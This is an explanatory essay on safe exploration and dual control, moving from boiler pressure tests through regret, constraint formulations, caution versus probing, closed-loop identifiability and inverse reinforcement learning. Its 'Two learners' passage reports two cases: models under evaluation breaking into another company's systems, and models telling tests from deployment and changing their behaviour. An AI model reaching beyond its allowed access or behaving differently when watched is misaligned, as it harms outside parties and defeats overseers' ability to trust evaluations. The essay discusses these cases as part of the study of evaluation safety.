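# The Conflict Between Learning About a System and Keeping It Safe While Learning

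## What the conflict is and when it arises

People often have to disturb an unfamiliar system to learn how it behaves, and the disturbance can cause the harm they hoped to avoid. Control theorists have worked on this problem since about 1960, when Alexander Feldbaum described dual control, in which the same actions steer a system and reveal how it works. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, researchers call the problem safe exploration.

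Suppose a technician must find out how a boiler behaves near its pressure limit. The drawings state how much pressure it should withstand, but a bad weld can make that figure wrong, and at ordinary working pressure a weak boiler may look just like a sound one. Raising the pressure would show whether the boiler is sound, but it might also burst it.

SLAC's *Pressure Test Procedures* (2021), the rules of a US accelerator laboratory, require a test of every new pressure system before use. One standard class of vessel is filled with water and tested at 1.3 times the maximum pressure allowed in service. If the test would open a relief valve, the mechanic removes the valve or clamps it shut, so the test suspends a protection in order to learn what the vessel can withstand. To compensate, the mechanic clears bystanders from an exclusion zone and fits temporary, higher-rated relief devices where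 practical. Water is preferred to gas because gas under pressure stores more energy.

Steamboat boilers kept exploding in the 1830s, and the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia set out to learn why. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the institute's committee thought it could not afford experiments and planned to send out questionnaires and review existing reports. After the federal government offered money, the investigators blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. Steamboat men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler, but a boiler also exploded when the investigators fed the steam in gradually.

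The boiler is the *system*. Its *state* is whatever about its present condition bears on what happens next, such as pressure, temperature and the soundness of the plates. An *action* is something the technician does to it, such as opening a valve. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that tries to give control engineers and machine-learning researchers a common vocabulary, write the relation as

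$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action, and $w_k$ a random disturbance. They split $f$ into a part that prior knowledge supplies and a part that the learner has to get from data. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that chooses an action from what the learner has observed so far. *Exploration* means acting in order to gain information, when the action does not look best on present knowledge. A *safety constraint* is a limit that must hold at every step, including while learning. For the technician, it might be that the pressure never passes the figure in the test plan.

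Suppose the plant earns more the harder it runs the boiler, up to some point. An operator who already knew the boiler's true strength would pick the best setting on the first day. The technician starts lower and may find that setting gradually or never. *Regret* is the technician's total shortfall relative to that operator or another chosen reference policy.

### Three things "safe" can mean

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning policies that maximize expected return where it matters to keep performance reasonable, or to respect safety constraints, during learning, deployment or both. At least three different demands fit that definition.

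The mildest is low cost along the way. The designer puts a price on each bad event and requires the expected total to stay within a budget $d$:

$$E\left[\sum_k c(x_k, u_k)\right] \le d$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts this constraint on expected cost among the most popular formulations, partly because it has the same mathematical form as the reward and so fits easily into existing algorithms. But it limits only the average, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adopts it, notes that it does not guarantee a cost below $d$ on every run. For example, a policy that bursts the boiler once in a thousand runs, with a cost of 500 when it does and zero otherwise, has an expected cost of 0.5 and so satisfies a limit of 1.

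A stricter requirement, which Brunke and colleagues call a hard constraint, is that a limit must hold at every step of every run. Their weaker categories are probabilistic constraints, which hold at each step with probability at least $p$, and soft constraints, which only discourage violations. Even when a violation is unlikely at each step, it can be likely over a whole run. If a limit holds with probability 0.999 at each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance of crossing it at least once is about 63%. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions between cars or voltage limits in a power system, and soft constraints where the learner can recover, as from a slight overspeed.

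Another demand is that the learner make no *irreversible error*, also called a catastrophe, which is a mistake that no later good action can make up for. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety in terms of the ability to return. Its examples include skiers, who avoid descending into a valley that has no lift. Roughly, an exploring policy is safe at level $\delta$ if, when someone calls off the experiment at an unpredictable moment, a return policy can bring the system home with probability at least $\delta$. In one example, the learner is certain that a route home exists, but the paper still counts going there as unsafe because the learner does not know which of two routes it is.

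A system can exceed a safety limit without harm or fail catastrophically while within it. Engineers testing a boiler deliberately exceed its service limit, and if the boiler holds, no harm is done. A corroded boiler may burst well below the limit on its plate, even if its operators follow every rule. A limit therefore protects against catastrophe only if whoever set it knew where catastrophe begins, which is often what the learner is trying to find out.

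### Why this is not the ordinary tradeoff

Textbooks on learning by trial and error usually start from the *exploration–exploitation tradeoff*. The plant can burn its usual coal or try a new grade that may be better or worse. A day on the new coal can reduce output but do no other harm. If a full day's output is one unit and the plant will run for a million days, a hundred days of trials add at most 100 units of regret, or 0.0001 per day averaged over the million days, and the plant can use what it learned for the rest of that time.

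Suppose the technician instead experiments with pressure, and the boiler bursts on day 50 and cannot be replaced. If the informed operator would have earned the full unit every day, the regret from that one trial is 999,950 units, which the technician cannot recover by using what they learned.

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error. Some models bound the loss from each action. Others restart the environment after each episode, or assume it is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe an ergodic environment as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption although it rarely holds in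 practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter cannot recover on its own from a crash.

The assumption also shapes the algorithms. Many exploration methods add a bonus for states and actions that the learner knows little about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that methods that choose actions at random, or view untried ones optimistically, make no attempt to avoid danger. An optimistic learner finds a pressure attractive because nobody has tried it. Liaw and Plaut argue that where errors are irreparable, a learner with little evidence should instead prefer doing nothing.

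### The argument

Put as strictly as possible, the case for a real conflict runs like this:

1. To do its task well, the learner must know how the system behaves where it has not yet tried it.
2. Only acting there can reveal this.
3. Acting there risks harm that no later action can undo.

Therefore the learner cannot both learn what it needs and be sure of staying safe.

If all three premises hold, it is hard to see how to avoid the conflict. But each premise is a claim about a particular learner and system, and each can be false.

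Whether someone needs to know a system's limits depends on the task. A technician who is content to run the boiler at half its rated pressure may never need to learn at what pressure it bursts. The plant then loses some output for as long as it runs, and that loss may be acceptable or ruinous.

People can often learn about a danger without exposing themselves to it, but only if they have some prior knowledge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* asks whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. Very little prior knowledge is enough to choose correctly, but somebody else must already have met tigers, and the learner must already know that tigers are the sort of thing to read about first. Without such knowledge, the learner can find out what an action does only by trying it. Liaw and Plaut describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two available actions,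 one unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad. The learner has no clue which is which and can only guess. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion in control theory: if the learner knows nothing about the dynamics, then for any starting point one can imagine a system that would leave the safe region at once. Safe learning therefore always requires some prior assumption, and the dispute is over how much the learner has to assume and where it could get the knowledge. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) suggests that theorists may have written so little about irreversible harm because of the question of how to model learning about new actions without trying them.

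Experimenters can sometimes remove the risk of irreversible harm by choosing a safer setting. The Franklin Institute used a quarry, and a quadcopter can try odd maneuvers far above the ground, where someone has time to rescue it. A safer experiment may also answer a narrower question. The water test reduces the harm from a burst, but it measures strength under pressure and reveals little about the effects of years of heat. The Franklin Institute found that metal with no water against it tended to weaken under repeated heating and cooling.

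The conclusion also depends on the word "sure". Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose $\delta$ because certainty is impossible in most environments, where some unlucky sequence of events can always break the system. The argument as stated doesn't apply to a learner that accepts a small chance of catastrophe. Whether anyone should accept that chance depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and how often the learner takes the risk.

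### What "unavoidable" could mean

Someone who calls the conflict unavoidable may be making any of three claims, which call for quite different evidence.

The claim may be that safe learning is impossible in principle, meaning that no policy can both learn and stay safe. Ahmadi and colleagues define this exactly. Their learner has a safety region and a set of candidate laws, one of which governs the system. It chooses starting points one at a time, and from each point the system must stay inside the region for a given number of steps under every candidate law that still fits the data. If no sequence of such starting points can narrow the candidates to the required accuracy, safe learning is impossible. There are also impossibility proofs for very general agents. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that an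 agent guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment will, given an assumption about its actual environment, end up destroyed or incapacitated.

A weaker claim is that safe learning is possible but *always* takes more resources than reckless learning. This is false, at least if the resource is measurements. For a noiseless linear system whose state has $n$ components, with safety required one step ahead, an algorithm by Ahmadi and colleagues either identifies the system exactly with at most $n$ safe measurements or proves that no sequence of safe measurements can. A reckless learner would in general also need $n$. Caution may still have other disadvantages. The same framework assigns a cost to each starting point, and the one with the lowest cost may be unsafe.

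The conflict may instead be *practical*, meaning that a safe method exists but takes more computation, money, time or expert help than people have. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a policy at a given safety level exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for the general case. Their algorithm avoids this problem by using a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but it therefore excludes some safe policies. The Franklin Institute's difficulties were more ordinary, since its tests took almost seven years and needed a government grant. More money would have eased those difficulties, but it can't overcome an impossibility proof unless it also makes new assumptions possible.

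### Two learners

Most of the theory concerns an agent exploring its environment, such as a program learning to fly a helicopter. The program is the learner and chooses each action itself, while the helicopter and the air around it are the system. If the program can't recognize danger, its designers have to build in any caution.

The other learner is *a developer testing an AI model*. A company that has trained a new model may run a *dangerous-capability evaluation* to find out whether the model could do something seriously harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack. The people running the test are the learner, and the model is the system. Their actions are the tasks they set, the tools they provide and the safeguards they leave on or switch off. Switching off the safeguards for the test looks much like clamping a relief valve. All three premises seem to apply. The developer needs to know the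 most that the model can do, ordinary use may never show it, and drawing it out could hurt somebody.

Unlike a boiler, which stays where it is during a test, a model with tools chooses actions that the tester did not specify. A mechanic can also work out roughly how far a boiler's pieces would fly, whereas a model's actions can reach people who never agreed to the test. For example, OpenAI (2026) reported that models under evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

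The model may also recognize the test. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific review, some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and alter their behavior accordingly. The equation for the boiler doesn't allow for this, because at a given pressure the plates hold or fail whether or not an inspector is present, so a test reading carries over to service. If a model suspects a test, the developer may learn how it behaves under observation but little about how it behaves otherwise. One remedy is to make the test harder to tell from real use by including real tools and real targets, but each step toward realism also gives the model more chance to do real damage.

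## Dual control: actions that both steer and inform

Even a learner who can repair every error, such as a plant operator trying a new grade of coal, must decide how much to lose now to do better later. The Soviet control theorist Feldbaum posed this as the problem of dual control in papers published in 1960 and 1961.

Rantzer's *Dual Control Revisited* gives the example of an antenna that has to point at a target. The controller measures only signal strength, which depends on the size of the pointing error, not its direction, so a single measurement doesn't show whether the target is to the left or the right. To find out, the controller has to turn the antenna one way and measure how the signal changes. If that is the wrong way, the signal gets worse for a while.

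### Why beliefs belong in the state

Two technicians with identical boilers at identical pressures may have different best next actions if one has ten years of test records and the other has none. A description of the boiler alone is therefore not enough to plan from, so Feldbaum's solution includes the controller's information about the system in the state. *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (Bar-Shalom, 1985) uses the term *information state* for anything that can replace the full record of past measurements and actions when predicting the future. In general, this is a probability distribution over the system's condition and its unknown parameters.

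Let $\xi_k$ be the belief at step $k$, and let $V_k(\xi_k)$ be the lowest expected cost from that step to the end. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates each step to the next:

$$V_k(\xi_k) = \min_u E\left[c(x_k,u) + V_{k+1}(\xi_{k+1}) \mid \xi_k, u\right]$$

One solves the equation backward from the last step. The action $u$ affects the next belief $\xi_{k+1}$ both by moving the system and by changing how informative the next measurement is. The controller chooses $u$ before that measurement arrives, so it averages over the possible results. The equation needs no separate bonus for gathering information, because it already counts information as worth exactly the later loss it is expected to prevent.

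Tse (1974), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, uses this point to distinguish two kinds of controller. A feedback controller, in Tse's sense, uses all past measurements but plans without considering what later ones will reveal, so any learning is "accidental". A closed-loop controller considers future measurements and can choose an action partly for what it will reveal.

Tse also explains why the equation can rarely be solved in practice. The belief may have infinitely many components, or gain more at every step. The function $V_k$ usually has no formula, so a computer would have to store it as a table, along with the best action for every belief. One problem that Bar-Shalom discusses has three state components and six unknown parameters. Even if the means, variances and covariances of these nine quantities described the belief completely, it would have 54 components. A table with ten values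 for each component would have $10^{54}$ entries.

In one well-known exception, where the system is linear with known parameters, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, the controller's actions don't affect the accuracy of its estimates. Probing then has no benefit, and the best policy is *certainty equivalence*, which means acting as if the current best estimate were the truth. This no longer holds if the strength of the control is unknown, because the unknown number then multiplies the action. Work on restricted versions of the problem continued in 2026 with *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* and *Minimax optimal dual control*, which treats the case of a single input.

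### One unknown number

The smallest useful example has one unknown parameter:

$$y = bu + e$$

Here $u$ might be how far a technician turns a valve, $y$ the resulting change in flow, and $b$ the unknown strength of the valve. The noise $e$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$. The technician believes that $b$ has mean $m$ and variance $P$, wants $y$ to equal a target $r$, and pays the square of the miss. The predicted output has mean $mu$ and variance $Pu^2 + s^2$, so the expected cost is

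$$(r - mu)^2 + Pu^2 + s^2$$

Certainty equivalence ignores the middle term and gives $u = r/m$. Minimizing the whole expression gives the cautious action

$$u = \frac{mr}{m^2 + P}$$

which is smaller, because a large action multiplies whatever error there is in the estimate of $b$. *Caution* here means acting less strongly because the effect of the action is uncertain.

After the technician sees $y$, the variance of $b$ falls to

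$$P' = \frac{Ps^2}{s^2 + u^2P}$$

assuming Gaussian beliefs and noise. A larger action leaves less variance. With $m$, $P$, $r$ and $s^2$ all equal to 1, the possible actions compare as follows.

| Action $u$ | Expected cost today | Variance of $b$ left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 (cautious) | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 (certainty equivalence) | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 0.2 |

Doing nothing has the same cost as certainty equivalence and yields no information. Moving from the cautious action to $u = 1$ raises the immediate cost by 0.5 and reduces the remaining variance from 0.8 to 0.5.

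Whether the larger first action is worth its extra 0.5 in expected squared error depends on how long the technician will go on using the valve. With an updated mean $m'$ and variance $P'$, the best cautious action on a later day has an expected squared error of $r^2P'/(m'^2 + P')$ plus the noise variance. Averaged over the possible measurements, the first term is about 0.487 after a first action of 0.5 and about 0.420 after a first action of 1, a reduction of about 0.067 a day. If the technician never updated the estimate again, the total reduction would exceed the extra 0.5 on the eighth later day. A technician who keeps learning would gain less from the early probe, since ordinary operation would supply some of the same information. With only one later day, the best first action is about 0.52, barely more than the cautious one.

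In other problems even a single later step justifies a deliberate probe. Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, solve a two-step problem exactly. The measurement has the same form as before, with noise variance 1, but the cost makes $-\theta$ the best action, where $\theta$ is the unknown parameter. If the current estimate of $\theta$ is $\hat\theta$ with variance $P$, the best first action minimizes

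$$u^2 + 2\hat\theta u + \frac{P}{1 + Pu^2}$$

The first two terms favor $-\hat\theta$, the certainty-equivalent action. The last term is the variance remaining at the second step, which shrinks as the action grows in magnitude.

If $\hat\theta = 0$, certainty equivalence means doing nothing. But with $P = 2$, the best action is about 0.71 in either direction, where the learner accepts a loss of 0.5 now to cut the remaining variance from 2 to 1. With $P$ at 1 or below, the best action is zero. So in this problem, probing is worthwhile only when the learner is uncertain enough. Wang and colleagues treat two steps as the longest horizon they can solve exactly. For ten steps, they reapply the two-step solution at each step. This did well in a small simulation study, but they warn that no approximate method reliably beats the others.

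### When caution stops the learning

A controller can become so cautious that it stops learning. Suppose the technician's estimate of the valve's strength is $m = 0.1$, with $P$, $r$ and $s^2$ still equal to 1. The cautious action is then about 0.1, and the measurement reduces the variance by only about 1%. If wear makes the valve's strength drift, and the variance grows by more than 1% between measurements, the technician ends each step more uncertain than before. The next action is then weaker and provides even less information. Control theorists call this the *turn-off phenomenon*. When $m = 0$, the cautious action is exactly zero, and the technician never learns anything, even if the valve doesn't drift.

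In *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark, Ritschel (2025) concludes that cautious control suits systems with constant or nearly constant parameters, but not time-varying systems in general. Turn-off, in which an uncertain controller nearly stops acting, mostly happens when the control has little effect or the control signal is small.

Caution in this sense lowers the expected cost of the next step but does not guarantee safety, because a system that needs quick correction may be harmed if the controller holds back. Bar-Shalom and a coauthor studied flutter, a dangerous vibration of aircraft wings. When a fighter releases equipment from under a wing, the wing's frequencies and damping change abruptly. If the controller is slow to identify the new behavior, the wing may become unstable or suffer structural damage. In their simulations, a controller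 that anticipated its own learning identified the wing's behavior faster than one using certainty equivalence.

Much of the early work on *adaptive control*, which uses controllers that adjust themselves as they learn about a system, took place in aviation. According to Rantzer, engineers between 1950 and 1970 had several adaptive schemes but no analysis of them, and there were disasters in flight tests. Rantzer's example is the crash of the X-15, a US rocket plane, on 15 November 1967. The one-line entry in Rantzer's short history does not establish that the adaptive controller caused the crash, let alone that it was probing.

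### Separating caution from probing

For larger problems nobody can read the tradeoff off a formula, so Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse approximated it. Their method plans a path as if there were no uncertainty, then works out how small deviations from that path would change the cost. The estimated cost of an action splits into three parts:

$$J = J_D + J_C + J_P$$

The deterministic part, $J_D$, is the cost along the planned path. The caution part, $J_C$, comes from uncertainty that the current action cannot reduce, though the action can make the system more or less sensitive to it. The probing part, $J_P$, comes from the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, weighted by how much that uncertainty will matter. A well-chosen disturbance can reduce this uncertainty.

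Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, show all three parts in a two-step problem with an unknown control strength. The deterministic part is lowest at a first action of 2.53. As the action increases, the caution part rises steadily and the probing part falls steadily. Caution has the stronger effect here, so the total is lowest at a smaller action, 1.33. The true optimum, which they found by extensive simulation, is 1.63, so the approximation gave a first action that was somewhat too small.

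The balance is different in other problems. Bar-Shalom describes an interception problem, with the six unknown parameters mentioned above, in which the probing part made up about 80% of the total cost. The dual controller improved on certainty equivalence by around 85%, although over only 20 simulated runs. Two models of the US economy, which economists had built from the same data under different assumptions, showed no such benefit. Caution dominated in the model with three state variables. The deterministic part dominated in the model with eleven, so certainty equivalence was nearly optimal there. Whether a cautious policy or an ordinary one seemed best for the same economy therefore depended on the model.

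The probing part can also create two separate locally optimal actions, because a strong push in either direction reveals the unknown parameter. In a scalar example, Bar-Shalom finds two such actions when the penalty for missing the final target is large. When the penalty is a tenth as large, only one remains, close to the certainty-equivalent action, because a better estimate no longer justifies a strong push.

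### The 1976 comparison

Bar-Shalom and Tse also compared six controllers in seven versions of their two-step problem, averaging over 10,000 simulated runs for each first action. Three were certainty equivalence, their own dual controller and the optimum found by search. Two were learning methods by the economists Elizabeth MacRae and Gregory Chow. The sixth, open-loop feedback, plans as though no more measurements will arrive and replans when one does. Two of the seven cases differ only in the starting estimate of the control strength $b$. The estimate is −0.5 in Case II and 0 in Case IV, where it gives no indication of which way an action will push the system.

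| Controller | Case II: first action | Case II: cost | Case IV: first action | Case IV: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 5.30 | 17.18 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Open-loop feedback | 2.69 | 12.53 | 0 | 24.10 |
| MacRae's method | 2.68 | 12.53 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Chow's method | 3.30 | 13.10 | 0 | 24.10 |
| Dual controller | 2.00 | 12.65 | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| Optimum | 2.46 | 12.50 | 1.67 | 17.60 |

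In Case IV neither direction looks better, so four of the controllers do nothing and learn nothing. The dual controller acts more strongly than it should but still achieves over 80% of the possible saving. In Case II every controller has some reason to act, and even an action chosen purely for control reveals a lot about $b$. The dual controller does slightly worse than open-loop feedback there, as it does in every case except IV.

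Bar-Shalom and Tse conclude that none of the methods is superior overall. They attribute the simpler method's good performance partly to the short horizon, since information gained at the first step can help only once. But Case IV shows that accidental learning depends on the ordinary action being informative. When that action is zero, the controller may have no way to make up for the missing information.

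### Approximate dual controllers

Since the exact solution cannot be found for most systems, engineers build approximations. Wittenmark (2002) explains in *Adaptive dual control* that many of these start from a cautious controller and add probing. According to Ritschel, the designer can do this by setting a minimum size for the action, capping the uncertainty the controller may leave, adding a test signal to the control, or including uncertainty in the cost function. A minimum action does not prevent turn-off, but it guarantees some disturbance when turn-off happens.

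Putting uncertainty in the cost requires a weight, and the result can be very sensitive to it. In the valve example, one of Ritschel's control laws reduces to

$$u = \frac{mr}{m^2 - \rho P}$$

where $\rho$ sets how much the controller values information. Setting $\rho = -1$ gives the cautious action of 0.5, and $\rho = 0$ gives certainty equivalence. With $\rho = 0.5$ the action is 2, and with $\rho = 0.9$ it is 10, at an expected cost of 182 today. Nothing in the formula limits how much the controller may spend on learning.

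*Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) is a recent example of the weighted approach. It uses *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again, and adds a weighted exploration term to the penalty for missing the target. In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) object that too large a weight worsens mission performance and too small a weight suppresses learning. They also point out that many dual controllers do not guarantee that exploration respects safety constraints.

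Their alternative gives probing a budget. The planner keeps a set of values that the unknown parameters could still have, and each measurement rules some of them out. Whenever it replans, it does the following:

1. It computes a backup plan that respects the safety constraints for every parameter value and disturbance it still considers possible.
2. It generates maneuvers that should be informative and that end by rejoining the backup plan.
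3. It rejects any maneuver that it cannot verify as safe.
4. It rejects any whose predicted extra cost would exceed the budget.
5. It carries out the remaining maneuver with the best score for reducing uncertainty, or follows the backup plan if none remains.

Every probe must therefore be safe, however valuable the information it would provide. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove that, under substantial assumptions, the system stays within its constraints and the total predicted cost of exploration stays within the budget. They assume that the true parameters lie in the starting set, the disturbances have a known bound, the controller observes the full state, and a safe backup plan exists every time the controller replans.

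In the 2025 simulations, a quadrotor drone had to reach a goal without knowing its air drag. Naveed and colleagues allowed the mission's cost to reach 110% of the cost under a conservative planner that never learned. The actual figure, including the cost of learning, was 82.5%, because the drone could fly less conservatively for the rest of the flight once it had narrowed down the drag.

However, most of the gain may not require deliberate probing. Naveed and colleagues compared their budgeted planner with one that learns passively, from ordinary driving alone, in a simulated race car with unknown tire grip. A lap took 244.85 seconds without learning, 77.10 with passive learning, and 76.40 with the budgeted planner. A planner with a weighted information term reduced the uncertainty slightly more but took 77.90 seconds, and it spent 71 seconds on informative driving, compared with 10.5 for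 the budgeted planner. The budgeted planner also performed best in three drone scenarios, with passive learning close behind in two of them. Ordinary flying and racing already reveal much about drag and grip, unlike the zero action in Case IV.

The race car's safety guarantee is weaker than the drone's. The planner simulates each maneuver 1,000 times and accepts it if the estimated upper bound on its failure rate is below a chosen tolerance. In matched tests on a slippery road, a tolerance of 1% led to no violations over eight seconds, while tolerances of 5% and 10% both admitted a maneuver that exceeded the tire-force limit. The guarantee also covers only one planning decision at a time, so it doesn't bound the chance of a violation over a whole lap.

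Stricter safety conditions can also limit learning. In a second 2025 simulation, the drone had two unknown drag coefficients and flew through a narrow corridor. Many of the informative maneuvers failed the safety check. By the end, the planner had narrowed the range for one coefficient by 88.8% but the range for the other by only 34%.

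## Identifiability: when safe data cannot settle the question

The drone in the narrow corridor learned much more about one drag coefficient than about the other. A longer flight might have evened this out. In some problems, though, the learner can never answer the question, no matter how much safe data it collects.

In the valve equation, $y = bu + e$, suppose the noise variance and the technician's starting variance for $b$ are both 1. If the technician always turns the valve by 0.1, the variance of $b$ after $n$ measurements is $1/(1 + 0.01n)$. It halves after 100 measurements, reaches 0.01 after 9,900, and keeps falling toward zero. If the technician always chooses $u = 0$, the output is pure noise whatever the value of $b$, so the variance stays at 1 however many measurements the technician takes.

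*Identifiability* is the property that different possible systems would produce different data, so that enough data can tell them apart. Write $P_\theta$ for the probability distribution of the data that a system with parameters $\theta$ would produce. The parameters are identifiable if

$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \ \text{ implies } \ \theta = \theta'$$

With $u = 0.1$ the strength of the valve is identifiable, and the technician only needs patience. With $u = 0$ it is not.

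Identifiability depends on the experiment because the data do. Let $P^e_\theta$ be the distribution of the data under experiment $e$. The parameters are identifiable relative to a set $\mathcal{E}$ of permitted experiments if no two different systems have the same $P^e_\theta$ for every $e$ in $\mathcal{E}$. Permitting more experiments can make the parameters identifiable but cannot make them unidentifiable. For a learner under a strict safety constraint, $\mathcal{E}$ contains only the experiments that would respect the constraint under every system the learner still considers possible.

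Suppose a technician knows that a boiler will burst at either 1.2 or 3 times its working pressure, but not which. Only tests below 1.2 times are permitted, because the boiler might burst at 1.2. If its readings below that point would be the same in either case, the technician can't learn from the permitted tests which limit is the real one, so no higher-pressure test ever becomes permitted.

### A controller that hides the system

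Feedback can hide a system's parameters even while the data look plentiful. Let $x_k$ be the deviation of the boiler's pressure from its target, and let

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + w_k$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of a deviation that remains at the next step if nobody acts, $b$ is the strength of the control and $w_k$ is random noise. A controller with gain $K$ corrects each deviation in proportion to its size, so $u_k = -Kx_k$. Substituting gives

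$$x_{k+1} = (a - bK)x_k + w_k$$

The technician knows $K$ and can estimate the coefficient $a - bK$ as accurately as the length of the record allows, but this one number is not enough to determine both $a$ and $b$. The system stays stable as long as the coefficient lies between −1 and 1. For two candidate systems, the coefficient depends on the gain as follows.

| Gain $K$ | $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | $a = 2$, $b = 3$ |
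|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.6 |

At a gain of 0.5 the two systems behave identically, as does every other system with $a = 0.5 + 0.5b$, so even years of records at that gain could not distinguish them. If the technician then raises the gain to 1.2 for a faster response, the first system settles more quickly. In the second, each deviation reverses sign and grows by 60% per step, so after ten steps it is about 110 times as large.

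Engineers often can't switch off the controller and try various inputs to settle the question. Enqvist's university lecture *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* gives reasons: the system may be unstable without its controller, a special experiment may cost too much, or the feedback may be an inherent part of the system. The second system in the table is unstable without its controller, and its deviation doubles at every step. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives another example of parameters that engineers can identify without a controller but not with one.

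### Remedies from system identification

Control engineers have studied this problem for decades. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) gives exact conditions for identifiability under a fixed linear controller with no outside signal. The boiler does not meet conditions of this kind, but there are several ways to make it identifiable.

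The technician can add a known signal $v_k$ to the control, so that $u_k = -Kx_k + v_k$. The next deviation then contains an extra term $bv_k$. Comparing this term with $v_k$ gives $b$, and the coefficient of $x_k$ then gives $a$. *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* (Battistelli and Tesi, 2015) states that a probing signal can in principle always restore identifiability, but that it drives the system away from the behavior the controller is meant to maintain.

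The technician can also alternate between gains. In lecture slides on almost the same example, Pelckmans (2010) shows that two gains give a unique answer exactly when they differ. With gains of 0.5 and 0.6, the two coefficients differ by $0.1b$. Battistelli and Tesi prove a general version for noise-free linear systems. If the unknown parameters have $M$ dimensions, almost any choice of $2M + 1$ controllers is enough under some technical conditions, provided each runs for some time. This gives five controllers for the boiler, although two suffice.

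With a more complicated controller, the technician may not need to switch. Suppose the technician sets $u_k = -0.5x_k - 0.1x_{k-1}$, which also uses the previous reading. The technician can then find two coefficients from the data, $a - 0.5b$ and $-0.1b$, which determine both $a$ and $b$. For systems with several inputs and outputs, *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* derives conditions under which a complex enough controller makes outside signals unnecessary.

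Finally, prior knowledge can replace an experiment. If the manufacturer has measured $b$, the record at a gain of 0.5 is enough to determine $a$.

Whether any of these experiments is safe also depends on prior knowledge. At a gain of 0.6, every system that fits the old record has the coefficient $0.5 - 0.1b$, which is stable only if $b$ lies between −5 and 15. If the technician knows that $b$ is in this range, the change to 0.6 is safe and identifies the system, although smaller changes take more data. If the technician has no bound on $b$, every change of gain, however small, would destabilize some system that fits the record. For instance, if $a = 50.5$ and $b = 100$, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the coefficient from 0.5 to −9.5. An outside signal could also be unsafe, because it shifts the pressure by $bv_k$, which could be any amount. Many experiments would then distinguish the candidate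 systems, but the technician doesn't know that any of them is safe.

Battistelli and Tesi rule this case out by assuming that the parameters lie in a known bounded set. They also show that identification and stability are compatible if one controller can stabilize every candidate system with a suitable margin. A whole range of controllers near it can then do so too, and switching among enough of them identifies the parameters. The guarantee covers stability, which allows the pressure to swing temporarily, but it doesn't cover a limit that must hold at every step.

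### Inferring goals from behavior

A similar problem arises when someone watches an agent and tries to work out what it is trying to achieve. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer knows the agent's environment, sees its policy, and looks for the reward function that the policy maximizes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of solutions in 2000. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$,

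$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state under the policy, so the condition requires that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to states of higher value. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes every policy optimal.

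Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only in units and starting point, and so lead to the same choices in every environment. They call this *representational* unidentifiability. *Experimental* unidentifiability, their term for the other kind, matters more because the competing rewards lead to the same choices in the observed environment but can lead to different choices in another.

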